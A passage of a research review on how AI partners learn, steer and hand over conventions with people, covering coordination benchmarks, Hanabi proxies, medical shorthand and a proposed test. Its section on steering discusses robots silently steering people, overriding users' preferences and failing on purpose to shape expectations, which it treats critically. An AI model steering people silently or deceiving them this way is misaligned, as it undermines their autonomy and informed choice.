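- a rendezvous, in which they have to meet at one of six landmarks;
- an assembly task, in which they build an object in one of five ways, taking turns to hold it while the other gets the next tool ready.

The table shows how much of the best achievable score each pair earned when every convention had a different value. "Best rival" is the best of the other methods in each case. The final agent had not trained with these adaptive partners.

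| Task | Fixed partners, best rival | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best rival | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 95% | 86% | 64% | 81% |
| Rendezvous | 88% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Assembly | 61% | 63% | 18% | 67% |

Sriraman and colleagues summarize their results as a gain of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0 to 5% with fixed ones, but the loss was sometimes larger. In a version of the assembly task where only some conventions were better than others, ConventionPlay scored 74 out of 100 with fixed partners, while the best rival scored 81. The gain shrank in the matching game when the adaptive partners followed simple hand-written rules.

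The loss comes from probing. When the partner was fixed on the least valuable convention in the matching game, most other agents matched it within 1 to 3 moves, while ConventionPlay took 3 to 6, or up to 30% of a 20-move game. The delay lowers the average score only a little because the wasted moves were worth little, but it might matter more to a person who cared about those moves.

In another test, adaptive partners stopped adapting after a set number of moves and just repeated their last action. When they stopped early, ConventionPlay had little time to learn what they could do and scored up to 5% less than the leading rivals. Its lead grew the longer they kept adapting. This fits the rule that probing helps when there is time left to benefit from a switch, though here the limit is how long the partner keeps adapting, not the length of the task.

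Steering also helped in some games where no convention was better than another. In the matching game with equal payoffs, ConventionPlay earned 87% of the achievable score with adaptive partners, compared with 73% for the best rival. In the assembly task, an agent based on k-level reasoning earned 89% with fixed partners but only 9% with adaptive ones. Sriraman and colleagues explain that two followers can each wait for the other to commit. An AI partner doesn't have this problem once a person has introduced a convention, because the person has already committed.

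All the partners in these tests were programs, so it is hard to say how the agent would do with people. The hand-written partners in the matching game copied the agent as soon as it chose an action on their list, and kept copying it to the end. A person might need several rounds to notice a probe, might take it for a mistake, or might be probing too. In an earlier version of the work, Sriraman and colleagues compare the problem to two strangers trying out languages until they find one they both speak, which treats each partner's repertoire as fixed. But people who work together for an hour can teach each other a convention that neither knew at the start.

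Like other agents that train with many partners, this one is unprepared for a convention unlike any in its training. Self-play also finds some conventions far more often than others. Sriraman and colleagues built a game in which some conventions were hard to discover. Giving each convention equal weight in training raised scores by up to 40%, though it can't help with a convention that self-play never found.

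### Training with partners that adapt

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use a similar hierarchy in *NestRL* and did test it with people. In their version of Overcooked, a divider splits the kitchen, and each of three salads needs one ingredient from each side. The two cooks play five episodes together, and in each they have 40 steps to deliver any one of the salads.

The lowest level consists of hand-written cooks that each always make the same salad. Adaptive partners train with these cooks, and the final agent trains only with the adaptive partners, whereas ConventionPlay's final agent also trains with fixed partners. At every level, the learner's partners have stopped changing, so it can't develop a private code with them. Agents that learned together without this safeguard delivered every time with their own training partner but only 19% of the time with others.

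The adaptive partners learned to wait, and in 86% of episodes they settled on a salad after the hand-written cook had. Two cooks who both wait deliver nothing, so the final agent learned to go first, and did so in 80% of episodes with adaptive partners it had never encountered. When it led, its partner first picked up an ingredient from the same salad 84% of the time.

A second kitchen had six salads, but each partner could make only two of them. To find out which two, the agent would pick up an ingredient and hold it. A partner who could use the ingredient responded after about 12 steps, compared with 29 for one who couldn't. The agent put its own ingredient on the plate, which was hard to undo, only after the partner had shown what it could make.

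| Agent | Success when partners could make every salad | Success when partners could make only some |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 82% | 77% |
| The same network, trained with fixed partners | 63% | not tested |
| Five other learning agents, trained with fixed partners | 35–56% | 28–41% |
| The same five, trained with adaptive partners | 68–92% | not tested |
| GPT-6.1, with no training on the task | 89% | 33% |

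The first column suggests that the choice of training partners matters more than the design of the network. All five of the other agents improved when they too trained with adaptive partners, and three of them then did better than NestRL, though one by only a point. In the second column, only NestRL had trained with adaptive partners, so its large lead there is little evidence that its network is better.

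The agent is also less skilled at probing than a reader might conclude from the 77%. In 87% of episodes, the first ingredient it chose was one the partner could use, probably partly because the agent remembered earlier episodes with the same partner. When the first ingredient was wrong, the agent switched 61% of the time, and 21% of the episodes in which it switched succeeded. The agent therefore recovered from a wrong first guess in only about 2% of all episodes.

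The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, received a written description of the kitchen and a summary of the earlier episodes, then chose from a short list of actions such as picking up or chopping an ingredient. It delivered every time with the hand-written cooks. It also led well, because a partner who can make everything will follow any sensible choice. It did badly when it had to infer what the partner could make. It learned slowly, with its success rate rising from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

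The comparison favours NestRL, which had trained with 30 partners produced the same way as the test partners, while GPT-6.1 had no practice. Neither agent could ask its partner anything, such as which salads it knew how to make. In most joint work, a language model could ask such questions.

Twenty-five people then played the first kitchen with NestRL and with PACE, one of the other agents, which was trained with fixed partners. The pairs delivered in 80% of episodes with NestRL and 52% with PACE. Deliveries became more frequent over successive episodes with NestRL but hardly changed with PACE. People felt less rushed with NestRL and, although it had learned to go first, rated it as more adaptive than PACE, 4.4 compared with 2.6 out of 7.

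But the study measured deliveries and ratings, not who chose the salad. All three salads were worth the same, so the agent never had to steer anyone away from a choice they preferred. The study is good evidence that people get on with an agent trained to lead when somebody has to, but it offers little evidence of how they would react to an agent that tried to replace a convention they had invented.

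Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek, who showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. ConventionPlay and NestRL avoid this problem by assuming that partners adapt by following a lead they recognize, which many people will do some of the time.

### Does steering manipulate people or wear them out?

An AI that probes its partner is experimenting on them, and people may reasonably object. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* notes that working with robots might reduce people's sense of autonomy by forcing them to meet the machine's needs. Nikolaidis and colleagues saw signs of this in pilot studies for the table task. Several people wanted to impose their own preference, and when the robot wouldn't adapt, people lost trust in it and hesitated to work with it again.

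People seem to put up with a short disagreement if the robot then gives way, which is the most plausible reading of the bottle experiment even with its missing warning. In the Overcooked study, people also reported less irritation and discouragement with NestRL than with PACE (4.3 versus 6.2 out of 7), although they may simply have enjoyed succeeding more often.

None of these experiments lasted longer than a single session. An AI that forgets a refusal overnight would probe the same person again the next morning, which would be exhausting if it happened every day. An AI partner that works with someone for months should at least remember that the person has declined, and raise the matter again only if something has changed.

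The charge of manipulation is harder to dismiss when the AI steers its partner silently. A person who switches to a new way of working because the old one keeps failing may never learn that they had a choice. If the AI openly proposes the change, the person can refuse. In the table experiment, the open request also got more people to switch than silent steering did, with no measurable loss of trust, so designers have no obvious reason to hide the attempt.

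Still, it is a little worrying that everyone complied, because the robot gave no reason and people had no way to check whether it was right. It was right about the door, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have refused a bad request. The packing robot that overlooks a sore shoulder could ask just as politely for the front of the bench. If it gives its reason ("I can reach the front faster"), the person can weigh that reason against anything the robot has missed.

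A robot can also override people without anyone intending it. In simulations of the bottle task, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that even users who never adapted sometimes ended up with the robot's bottle. These users had started by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot identified them as unlikely to adapt, its arm was so close to its own goal that it continued toward it. A robot should settle the disagreement before it does something it can't easily reverse.

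Some steering is deliberately deceptive, or close to it. In their overview of this research, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a robot that may fail at an action on purpose so that a person learns what it can and can't do. The idea is that people revise their expectations after seeing an action go wrong. The failure shows a real limit, and it may do less harm early in a task than later. But the person is likely to think it was an accident, and a robot that can speak could tell them about the limit instead.

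## What changes when people outside the pair must understand the convention?

The experiments on steering involved only two partners, but other people often have to work with a pair's conventions. When the person who packs parcels with the robot goes home, a colleague takes over the bench. If the colleague doesn't know that the left side is for fragile items, the robot will wrap tins of paint and leave the glasses unwrapped. Nobody wrote the rule down during the first shift because both partners were already following it. A manager who checks the robot's work, or a trainee who joins halfway through the shift, would be puzzled too.

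### Listening in

In 1989, the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how much outsiders learn by listening. Pairs of people matched picture cards over several rounds, much as in the tangram experiments, and overhearers tried to match the same cards from the conversation alone. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. The partners being addressed matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word from the start matched only about 80% of the cards in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started in the third round did worst, at 68–73%, even when they could pause the recording.

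Overhearers can fall behind when they are confused because, unlike the partner, they can't pause the conversation to ask a question. The director also stops describing a card once the partner has understood it, whether or not anyone else has. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that overhearers recalled less of a conversation than the people in it, and were worse at remembering who had said what. A supervisor's memory of sitting in on the work is therefore a poor substitute for a written record.

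Outsiders can still understand many improvised names. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) showed people single exchanges from other groups' tangram games and asked which of 12 figures the speaker meant. They chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Exchanges with more unusual wording were harder to interpret.

Boyce and colleagues then picked ten games with especially idiosyncratic names and had 196 people read one game each. The odds of a correct choice were about twice as high for people who read the exchanges in their original order as for people who read them shuffled. The original players' odds were about four times those of the people who read in order, though the players may also have tried harder. Someone who inherits a log of a pair's work should therefore read it from the beginning, but will probably still understand less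 than someone who took part.

Tangrams are also a fairly easy case, because the figure called "the ice skater" looks like one, whereas nothing about the left side of a bench suggests that the items there are fragile.

### AI models as overhearers

An AI that joins a project late can at least read the entire log. Wang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models, which process pictures and text, on transcripts of ten pairs of students. Each pair had matched ten pictures of baskets in four rounds and ten pictures of dogs in another four. The models saw the same pictures plus three extras, and had to work out the order in which the director, the student giving the descriptions, had described them.

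The students had matched every picture correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average score of any model in any round, 76.5%, and none of the three open-weight models scored above 43%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o improved by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points a round if they started with the first conversation, but most of the other models improved less or not at all. Zeng and colleagues note that the models did much worse than Schober and Clark's human overhearers, although the two studies used different conversations.

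The models struggled partly because they had to keep track of a long task. When Wang and colleagues gave two of the models one description at a time, first-round accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points in three of four tests. When they gave the models all four conversations at once, accuracy fell in the later rounds. All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

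Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, found a form of history that helped much more. They gave four models earlier exchanges from the ten games with idiosyncratic names, each followed by the correct figure. Without any history, the models did only slightly better than chance. They reached about 80% with earlier exchanges from the same game, but only 30–50% with exchanges from other games. They also did poorly when the history left out exchanges about the figure in question. The models apparently couldn't infer a group's name for one figure from its names for the others, so they needed something close to a glossary of that group's names.

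An AI that supervises a pair also has to notice when the partners only seem to agree. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested models on 128 conversations in which one person guided another along a route and their maps differed slightly. If one map shows two parked vans and the other shows one, both people may say "the parked van" and mean different vans. The models had to judge whether the two people meant the same landmark at that point in the conversation.

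The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, read the conversation either alone or with both maps.

| What the model received | Correct when the two meant the same landmark | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 59% | 68% |
| Conversation and both maps | 82% | 52% |

The maps improved the model's overall performance but made it miss more of the cases that a supervisor most needs to catch. Written descriptions of the maps had a similar effect, but blank images did not. The model seemed to treat a landmark's appearance on the maps as a sign that the two people had agreed on it. Li and colleagues tested only small models, and the bias varied between them. If larger models share it, a supervising AI could see a pair use the same word repeatedly and not notice that each partner means something different by it.

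### How medicine restricts shorthand

Medical shorthand often reaches people who don't know it, because nurses, other doctors and patients may all read what one doctor writes. The title of *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026) comes from a surgeon's note telling a patient not to bend, lift or twist, which the patient could easily have read as advice not to eat bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwiches. Harshe and colleagues asked hospital staff to collect unfamiliar acronyms and had to list two of them, AVCOOBTC and WOALS, as "unknown".

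Many medical abbreviations are standard within a specialty, but some seem to be improvised. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* (Toomath and Hibbert, 2025) reports 350 different abbreviations in 200 letters from an Australian hospital. Almost 80% of them appeared in five letters or fewer, which suggests that individual doctors made them up. Writers also seldom explain their abbreviations. *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records* cites a study in which more than 90% of surgical notes contained abbreviations and none defined them.

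Misreadings can do serious harm. In the United States, a national programme for reporting medication errors attributed 29,974 errors, 4.7% of the total, to misread abbreviations between 2004 and 2006. In a separate case, doctors believed for four years that a patient had cerebral palsy because someone had misread "CP", which the original author had used for cleft palate.

The Joint Commission, which certifies American healthcare organizations, publishes a "Do Not Use" list of dangerous abbreviations. For example, it bans "MS", which can mean either morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. It also prohibits acronyms in consent forms and discharge instructions, which patients have to understand.

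Good evidence shows that such rules change what doctors write. Toomath and Hibbert describe a Saudi hospital where abbreviations fell by 65% after staff training and a ban. They also describe a trial with 59 trainee doctors, some of whom couldn't save a computer note until they had written certain abbreviations in full. These doctors also reduced the abbreviations in their handwritten notes more than doctors whose software corrected the abbreviations for them.

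Evidence that the rules protect patients is less direct, because these studies counted abbreviations, not injuries. But full terms do help patients understand medical records. In one experiment that Harshe and colleagues cite, patients' comprehension rose from 62% to 95% when full terms replaced acronyms.

Shorthand can also waste more time than it saves. Harshe and colleagues cite an estimate that an acronym saves its writer about 20.5 seconds, while a reader who has to decipher it loses between 12 and 84.5 seconds. Even at the quickest rate, two readers lose 24 seconds, more than the writer saved. At the slowest rate, the writer would have to use the acronym five times to make up for one reader's delay. Two colleagues who both know an abbreviation lose no time deciphering it, so it can save time in their conversation but waste time in a letter to someone who doesn't know it.

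### When an AI remembers private terms

An AI system with long-term memory can bring a term back months after a person last used it, when it may no longer fit. *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) proposes that such a system keep a history of each private term: who introduced it, how the other partner responded, and how its meaning has changed. The system labels each term as proposed, negotiated, emerging, established, contested or retired. The user can inspect, correct or delete the history.

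Ueno gives the example of a raccoon emoji that a user and an AI companion come to use for absurd mishaps that nobody could have prevented. Before using it again, the AI should check that:

- the term belongs to this user and not another;
- the user has actually taken it up;
- the user hasn't since disputed or retired it;
- it suits the occasion and the place where it will appear.

Replying to news of a death with a raccoon emoji would be cruel, and a private joke may embarrass the user if it appears on a shared screen. If the user says the emoji no longer means what it did, the AI should update its record instead of defending the old meaning.

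Ueno also warns against mistaking the AI's own habits for agreement. An AI's repeated use of a term it invented is not evidence that the user has adopted it, and a user who doesn't object may just be confused or tired. In a prototype for the Apple Watch, a language model classifies what the user has done, and fixed rules turn this into a score. The system saves a new symbol only if the score reaches 80. A symbol gets 55 points if the user explicitly defines its meaning and another 25 if the user chose it, which is just enough. A symbol the AI suggests never qualifies unless the user shows some sign of accepting it.

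The prototype is much simpler than the proposal and stores only the latest symbol, not its meaning or history. Ueno set the scores by judgment and hasn't tested with users whether the full system would prevent misunderstandings. The proposal also covers only one person and one AI, so at work the record would need to include who else knows each term. Partial pooling can stop an AI from expecting strangers to know a partner's terms, but the AI also needs information about who will read what it writes.

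Even an officially approved term can mislead in a new setting. Harshe and colleagues found that "AA" means Alcoholics Anonymous on one Florida hospital's approved list and acute appendectomy on an Idaho hospital's. An AI assistant that moved between these hospitals with the same doctor could record a drinking problem for a patient whose appendix had been removed. An AI program for writing medical notes has already made a similar mistake, turning "Sciton BBL", a light treatment for facial skin, into a Brazilian butt lift.

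### Translating for everyone else

An AI partner can often use the improvised term with the person who invented it and the standard term in anything other people will read. Toomath and Hibbert tried something similar with junior doctors. They emailed instructions for setting up prompts for 11 abbreviations in the hospital's software. When a doctor typed "HTN", for example, the software offered "hypertension", which the doctor could accept by pressing Enter.

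Ten weeks later, the 11 abbreviations appeared 146 times in 200 letters, down 44% from 259 times in 200 letters beforehand. But the email also warned doctors about the dangers of abbreviations, and Toomath and Hibbert think this warning had the larger effect. They don't know how many doctors set up the prompts, and they had no comparison group. The study shows that translation is cheap and practical, but not how much it helps by itself.

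Translation is more reliable while the author is still available. Toomath and Hibbert point out that programs that expand abbreviations in old records make errors, and recommend expanding them as the doctor writes. An AI partner can do even better by recording what a term means when the person introduces it, and asking if it isn't sure, so it doesn't have to guess six months later, when the person may have left.

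Many improvised terms have no standard equivalent. For these, the AI can describe the thing once and give the private name beside it, or attach a glossary. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the glossary should cover every term separately, with an example of what it refers to, because a reader may not be able to work out one term from the others. A convention without words can be labelled too. The packing robot's partner could put a "fragile" sign on the left of the bench, or the pair could return to the usual layout before the next shift.

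People don't always explain their private terms to outsiders. Directors in the tangram experiments went back to longer descriptions when a newcomer joined, but doctors often leave their shorthand in letters to readers they never meet. One reason may be that a newcomer can look confused or ask a question on the spot, while the reader of a letter can't. An AI that helps write a handover note could point out the private terms before the person sends it.

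A later translation doesn't help someone who has to follow the work as it happens. Zeng and colleagues note that partners need to be much surer that they understand each other in air traffic control than in a chat at the checkout. If a supervisor may have to step in within seconds, or a misunderstanding could injure someone, the AI and its partner should use the standard terms with each other too, even if they take longer.

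## How can adoption of an invented convention be tested?

A designer who wants an AI partner to learn a person's private signal, and to drop it when the person does, needs to test whether it can do both. The usual test pairs an agent with unfamiliar partners and averages the scores. A high average might mean that the agent learned each partner's conventions, that it already knew them, or that it played in a way that didn't depend on them.

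Most test partners keep to one convention throughout, so these tests show little about how an agent plays with a more flexible partner. In the Overcooked experiments by Biswas and colleagues, learning agents trained with fixed partners succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners, but did much worse with partners who adapted to them.

### Adaptation regret

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, propose a way to measure how quickly an agent improves with a new partner. Their measure, adaptation regret, counts the points a pair loses while the agent is learning. For a learner *i* and a partner *j*, it is

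R(*i*, *j*) = *T* *C*\*(*j*) − E[Σ*ₜ* *Cₜ*(*i*, *j*)].

Here *T* is the number of games, *C*\*(*j*) is the highest score anyone could achieve with partner *j*, and *Cₜ*(*i*, *j*) is the pair's actual score in game *t*. E is the average over many repetitions.

Regret, the total number of points an agent falls short of the maximum, can be the same for an agent that learns and one that doesn't. Suppose two agents each play ten games of Hanabi with the same partner, and the maximum score is 25. The first agent scores 15 every time, so it loses 10 points a game and its regret is 100. The second scores 5 in each of the first five games and 25 in each of the last five, so its regret is also 100. Nekoei and colleagues acknowledge that regret mixes an agent's starting level with its speed of learning, so they also report scores at several points along the way.

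The result also depends on *C*\*, which Nekoei and colleagues set to 25 for every partner. Some partners may be unable to reach 25 with anyone, and this setting allows a partner who is hard to adapt to to dominate an agent's total. A fairer value for each partner is the score of an agent trained specifically to play with that partner.

Nekoei and colleagues chose sets of five partners, each of which played well with at least one teammate. They measured a set's diversity as 1 minus the average cross-play score divided by 25, so a set that averaged 5 points in cross-play had a diversity of 0.8. The partners never changed, while the learners continued to train by trial and error.

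The learners needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained by a different method. Better training settings helped, but every method still needed at least thousands of games to adapt well to a group of partners. The off-belief agent ended with the highest score but wasn't the fastest learner. With the most diverse partners, a much simpler agent was ahead of it after 20,000 games but had fallen behind after 200,000.

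A person who plays Hanabi with an AI partner might play a dozen games. But the figure of millions applies to the Hanabi agents of 2023, whose original training hadn't taught them to adapt quickly and who learned only by gradually adjusting their networks. It isn't a general limit, because a language model can pick up a new term from one message.

### Human proxies and the AH2AC2 challenge

Experiments with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly, so the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) tests Hanabi agents by having them play with human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play. Dizdarević and colleagues built four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

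They began with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's next move from the game so far. They trained the networks on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. The clones were fragile, probably because a clone that reaches an unfamiliar position has no example to copy. When the two-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in 11% to 18% of games. The three-player clones did so in 66% to 76%.

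Dizdarević and colleagues then let each clone continue to learn by playing with copies of itself. The training minimized

(1 − λ) L + λ D,

where L is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which rewards higher scores, and D measures how far the program's choices have drifted from the original clone's. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the training holds the program to human-like play. After this step, every proxy scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games, and the two-player proxies averaged about 23 points with copies of themselves.

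The proxies still played much like people. In unseen two-player games, a proxy's top prediction matched the person's move 63% of the time, and its top four predictions included that move 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did.

Teams that enter the challenge can train their agents on 3,079 of the human games. The organizers keep the proxies and the remaining games private, so nobody can train directly with the test partners. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The organizers publish the mean and median scores. In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's moves in games it hasn't seen.

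The table shows the first two-player results.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone of the open games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone of the open games, refined as the proxies were | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
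| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the H-group conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the description | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone of the open games | 2.12 | 0 |

The best entrant used no human data. The best-response method scored 22.59 when Dizdarević and colleagues gave it a clone trained on the full collection of games, so its lower score in the table comes from having few games to learn from. Other-Play's median is well above its mean because many of its games went well but others scored zero.

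DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, and newer models would probably do better. Its score nearly doubled when it received a written description of the H-group conventions, which the people in the data had used. So a language model can benefit from being told a standard convention, but the challenge doesn't test whether it could learn a new one from its partner's play.

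### What a cloned player leaves out

There is some reason to doubt that a proxy would ever do what the woman with the neighbour hint did, or catch on if its partner did it. The players in these games already shared many conventions, so they seldom needed to invent any. If a pair did invent a signal, it would appear in only a handful of that pair's games, and a program that learns what people usually do would give it almost no probability. Further practice with copies of itself might lead a proxy to develop new signals, but the penalty for drifting from the clone discourages that.

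Fukushima and Puphal tested how well cloning preserves a player's conventions. Their clone trained on 1,700 human games couldn't use hints that point to one card and mean another. To check whether the cloning method caused this failure, they also cloned a level-5 off-belief agent. They compared the clone with the original by convention gap, which is how much less often cards fail than the literal content of the hints predicts. Across situations in the game, the correlation between the two sets of gaps was 0.84 with 1,858 training games, 0.92 with 5,000 and 0.97 with 20,000. Cloning can therefore reproduce a player's conventions if the data contain enough examples.

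The human clone learned the most common convention. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint on that card, its gap was +59.9 percentage points, about the same as the level-5 agent's +56.8. But when it played a newest card that no hint had pointed to, the card failed 95.5% of the time, and its gap was −32.0 points, compared with +48.8 for people. People usually make this play in response to a hint on another card, and the clone seems to have copied the play without learning when to make it.

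The clone made few of these plays, so the figures are rough. Its partner may also have contributed, since a level-5 agent tends to hint playable cards, and the cards it doesn't hint are often bad. This can't be the whole explanation, because a clone of the level-5 agent trained on a similar number of games had a gap of +2.6 with the same partner. The human clone's losses depended on how rarely people used a convention, not on how much it helped them. Plays of unhinted cards made up only about 2% of the training data, and a signal that one pair invented for one evening would be far rarer.

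The actual AH2AC2 proxies may do better than Fukushima and Puphal's human clone, which scored zero in every game with a copy of itself. The proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then practised further. Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the proxies, but they note that clones improve with more data.

Dizdarević and colleagues also point out that a proxy can still adapt even though its network no longer changes. It takes the whole game so far into account, so an unexpected hint can affect how it interprets later ones. But it learned how to react only from people who shared the H-group conventions, and they may have treated an odd hint as a mistake. Its memory also seems to cover only one game, so a person who taught it a code in the first game would have to teach it again in the second.

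A high AH2AC2 score is good evidence that an agent can play with people who use the community's conventions, but weak evidence that it can learn a convention that a partner invents. Dizdarević and colleagues accept that the proxies still need to be validated in games with people. A useful check would be to have the same player use the neighbour hint with a proxy and with experienced human players, and compare how soon each starts to play the right card.

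### Why the person's opinion matters

Even scores from games with real people may not show what those people think of their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The players didn't know which was which. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better.

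Three people scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the Other-Play agent, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the survey allowed. The 19 most experienced players rated the Other-Play agent worse than the other ten did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. After the agent had ignored several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported little mental effort with the Other-Play agent because they had given up on working with it, so low effort is not always a good sign.

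*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 241 people. Off-belief agents, which also learned to play, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, above SmartBot's, so people did not dislike SmartBot's rival simply because it had learned to play. When an agent that played at random was left out, the correlation between a team's average score and the person's rating was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

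This experiment also gave people a button to press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where people pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI already had enough information to know that the card wouldn't fit. In a test of conventions, the same button could record when a person feels the AI has ignored a signal. Researchers could also use the questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). The paper tried them with people who played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent or a learned one.

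### Tests in which the partner changes

Some researchers change the partner's behaviour partway through a test. In *CooT* (2025), an agent plays a few games of Overcooked with one partner and is then paired with another. One partner prefers to keep moving, one prefers to stand still, and one avoids fetching dishes. The researchers count the games until the agent scores as well as it would have without the switch. It took 3.67 games on average and never more than six. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the switch comes halfway through a game. A version of the agent that couldn't revise its beliefs about its partner scored less in the second half.

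These tests measure how fast an agent adjusts, but the agent doesn't have to learn a new meaning. For example, it can see that its partner never fetches dishes and start fetching them itself. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent can learn a new meaning. In its game, a speaker sees a goal colour and sends a message to a listener, who has to move to the matching landmark. At a chosen point, the experimenters change which landmark goes with which colour, so the pair's code may stop working. But this happens while both agents are still being trained, and the change comes from the task rather than the partner.

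*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt to a partner using only the record of their play together, without further training. The agents generally failed to adapt. The benchmark uses four families of hand-written partners, all in a version of Overcooked. The paper leaves open whether the result would hold for the kind of conventions people form in Hanabi.

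The nearest precedent may be a November 2026 experiment with the card game The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and have to play them all in ascending order. They can't communicate, so the only clue to the other player's cards is how long that player waits. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) had 150 people and several AI models play with scripted partners.

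One kind of partner waited in proportion to the distance between the last card played and its own lowest card. It started at half a second per number, so with a 20 on the table and a 50 in hand, it would wait 15 seconds. Another kind also inferred that if the other player hadn't played yet, they probably had a high card. The table shows how often people and GPT-6 Astra played a card too early with versions of these partners that also adjusted their tempo to the other player.

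| Player and partner | First third of the game | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| People, with the proportional partner | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People, with the partner that interpreted silence | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6, with the proportional partner | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6, with the partner that interpreted silence | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The scripted partners' own error rates changed by less than 1.5 points in the games with people, so most of the improvement came from the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted little. This is convincing for the proportional partner, but with the other partner, GPT-6's errors fell by more than a quarter, about the same share as people's, and GPT-6 played far fewer games. It also made fewer errors than people from the start, so it had less room to improve.

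The experiment has two features that a test of invented conventions needs: a partner whose rule the experimenters know, and people who do the same task for comparison. But the partner follows the rule from the first card, and the rule is easy to guess because a long wait suggests a high card, so the player only has to learn the tempo.

### A direct test

None of these experiments tests whether an agent adopts an arbitrary convention that its partner introduces partway through a task. The test proposed below combines existing methods to do this, but it is not an established benchmark.

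In each round, one player sees which of four bins holds the part the pair needs, and the AI has to fetch it. The player signals by pressing one of four coloured buttons. Both know a chart that assigns each colour its own bin. The player follows the chart for eight rounds. From round 9, without warning, the player uses a new pairing that changes the bin for every colour. A program chooses the new pairing at random for each session, so the AI can't know it from training. After every round, both players see which bin held the part.

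A correct fetch under the new pairing always earns 5 points. Under the chart, it earns 3, 5 or 7 points, depending on the session, so the new pairing can be better than the chart, equal to it or worse. Both players know these values. The experimenters schedule the colours so that each comes up equally often.

| Rounds | What happens | What the experimenters measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The partner follows the chart | Whether the AI can do the basic task |
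| 9–20 | The partner uses the new pairing | Rounds to uptake and points lost |
| 21–24 | The AI sees the bin and gives the signal | Whether the AI uses the new pairing |
| 25–28 | A newcomer who knows only the chart takes over | Whether the AI wrongly carries the new pairing over |
| 29–32 | The first partner returns and uses the new pairing | Whether the AI still remembers it |
| 33–40 | The first partner goes back to the chart | Rounds until the AI drops the new pairing |

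The number of rounds to uptake is counted from round 9 through the AI's last mistake before round 21. An AI that misses rounds 9, 10 and 12 has taken up the pairing after four rounds. One that misses rounds 9, 14 and 20 has lost the same number of points but hasn't learned the pairing reliably. In some sessions, the partner should also press one wrong button in round 5 and then go back to the chart. An AI that treats this slip as a new rule adopts conventions too quickly.

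**Use.** An AI that fetches the right part may still signal with the chart's colours on its own turn. If the partner understands both codes, the pair loses no points, so this won't show in the score. In a version with words, the partner could invent names for odd shapes, and the experimenters could count how many the AI reuses. Zeng and colleagues advise reading such counts together with the length of the messages. The experimenters would also need Wang and colleagues' control with made-up pairs, to rule out words the two would have shared anyway.

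**Newcomers.** When a new partner takes over, the AI should know it, as a person in the room would. It should then go back to the chart at once, because nothing suggests that the newcomer knows the private code. When the first partner returns, the AI should be able to use the code again without relearning it.

A test of release checks whether the AI stops using the private code when its partner returns to the chart. If the partner switches silently, the AI will almost inevitably miss the first round, but if the partner announces the change, the AI should get that round right. An AI that keeps using the private code for several more rounds has learned a habit rather than a convention, because a convention depends on what the partner is expected to do.

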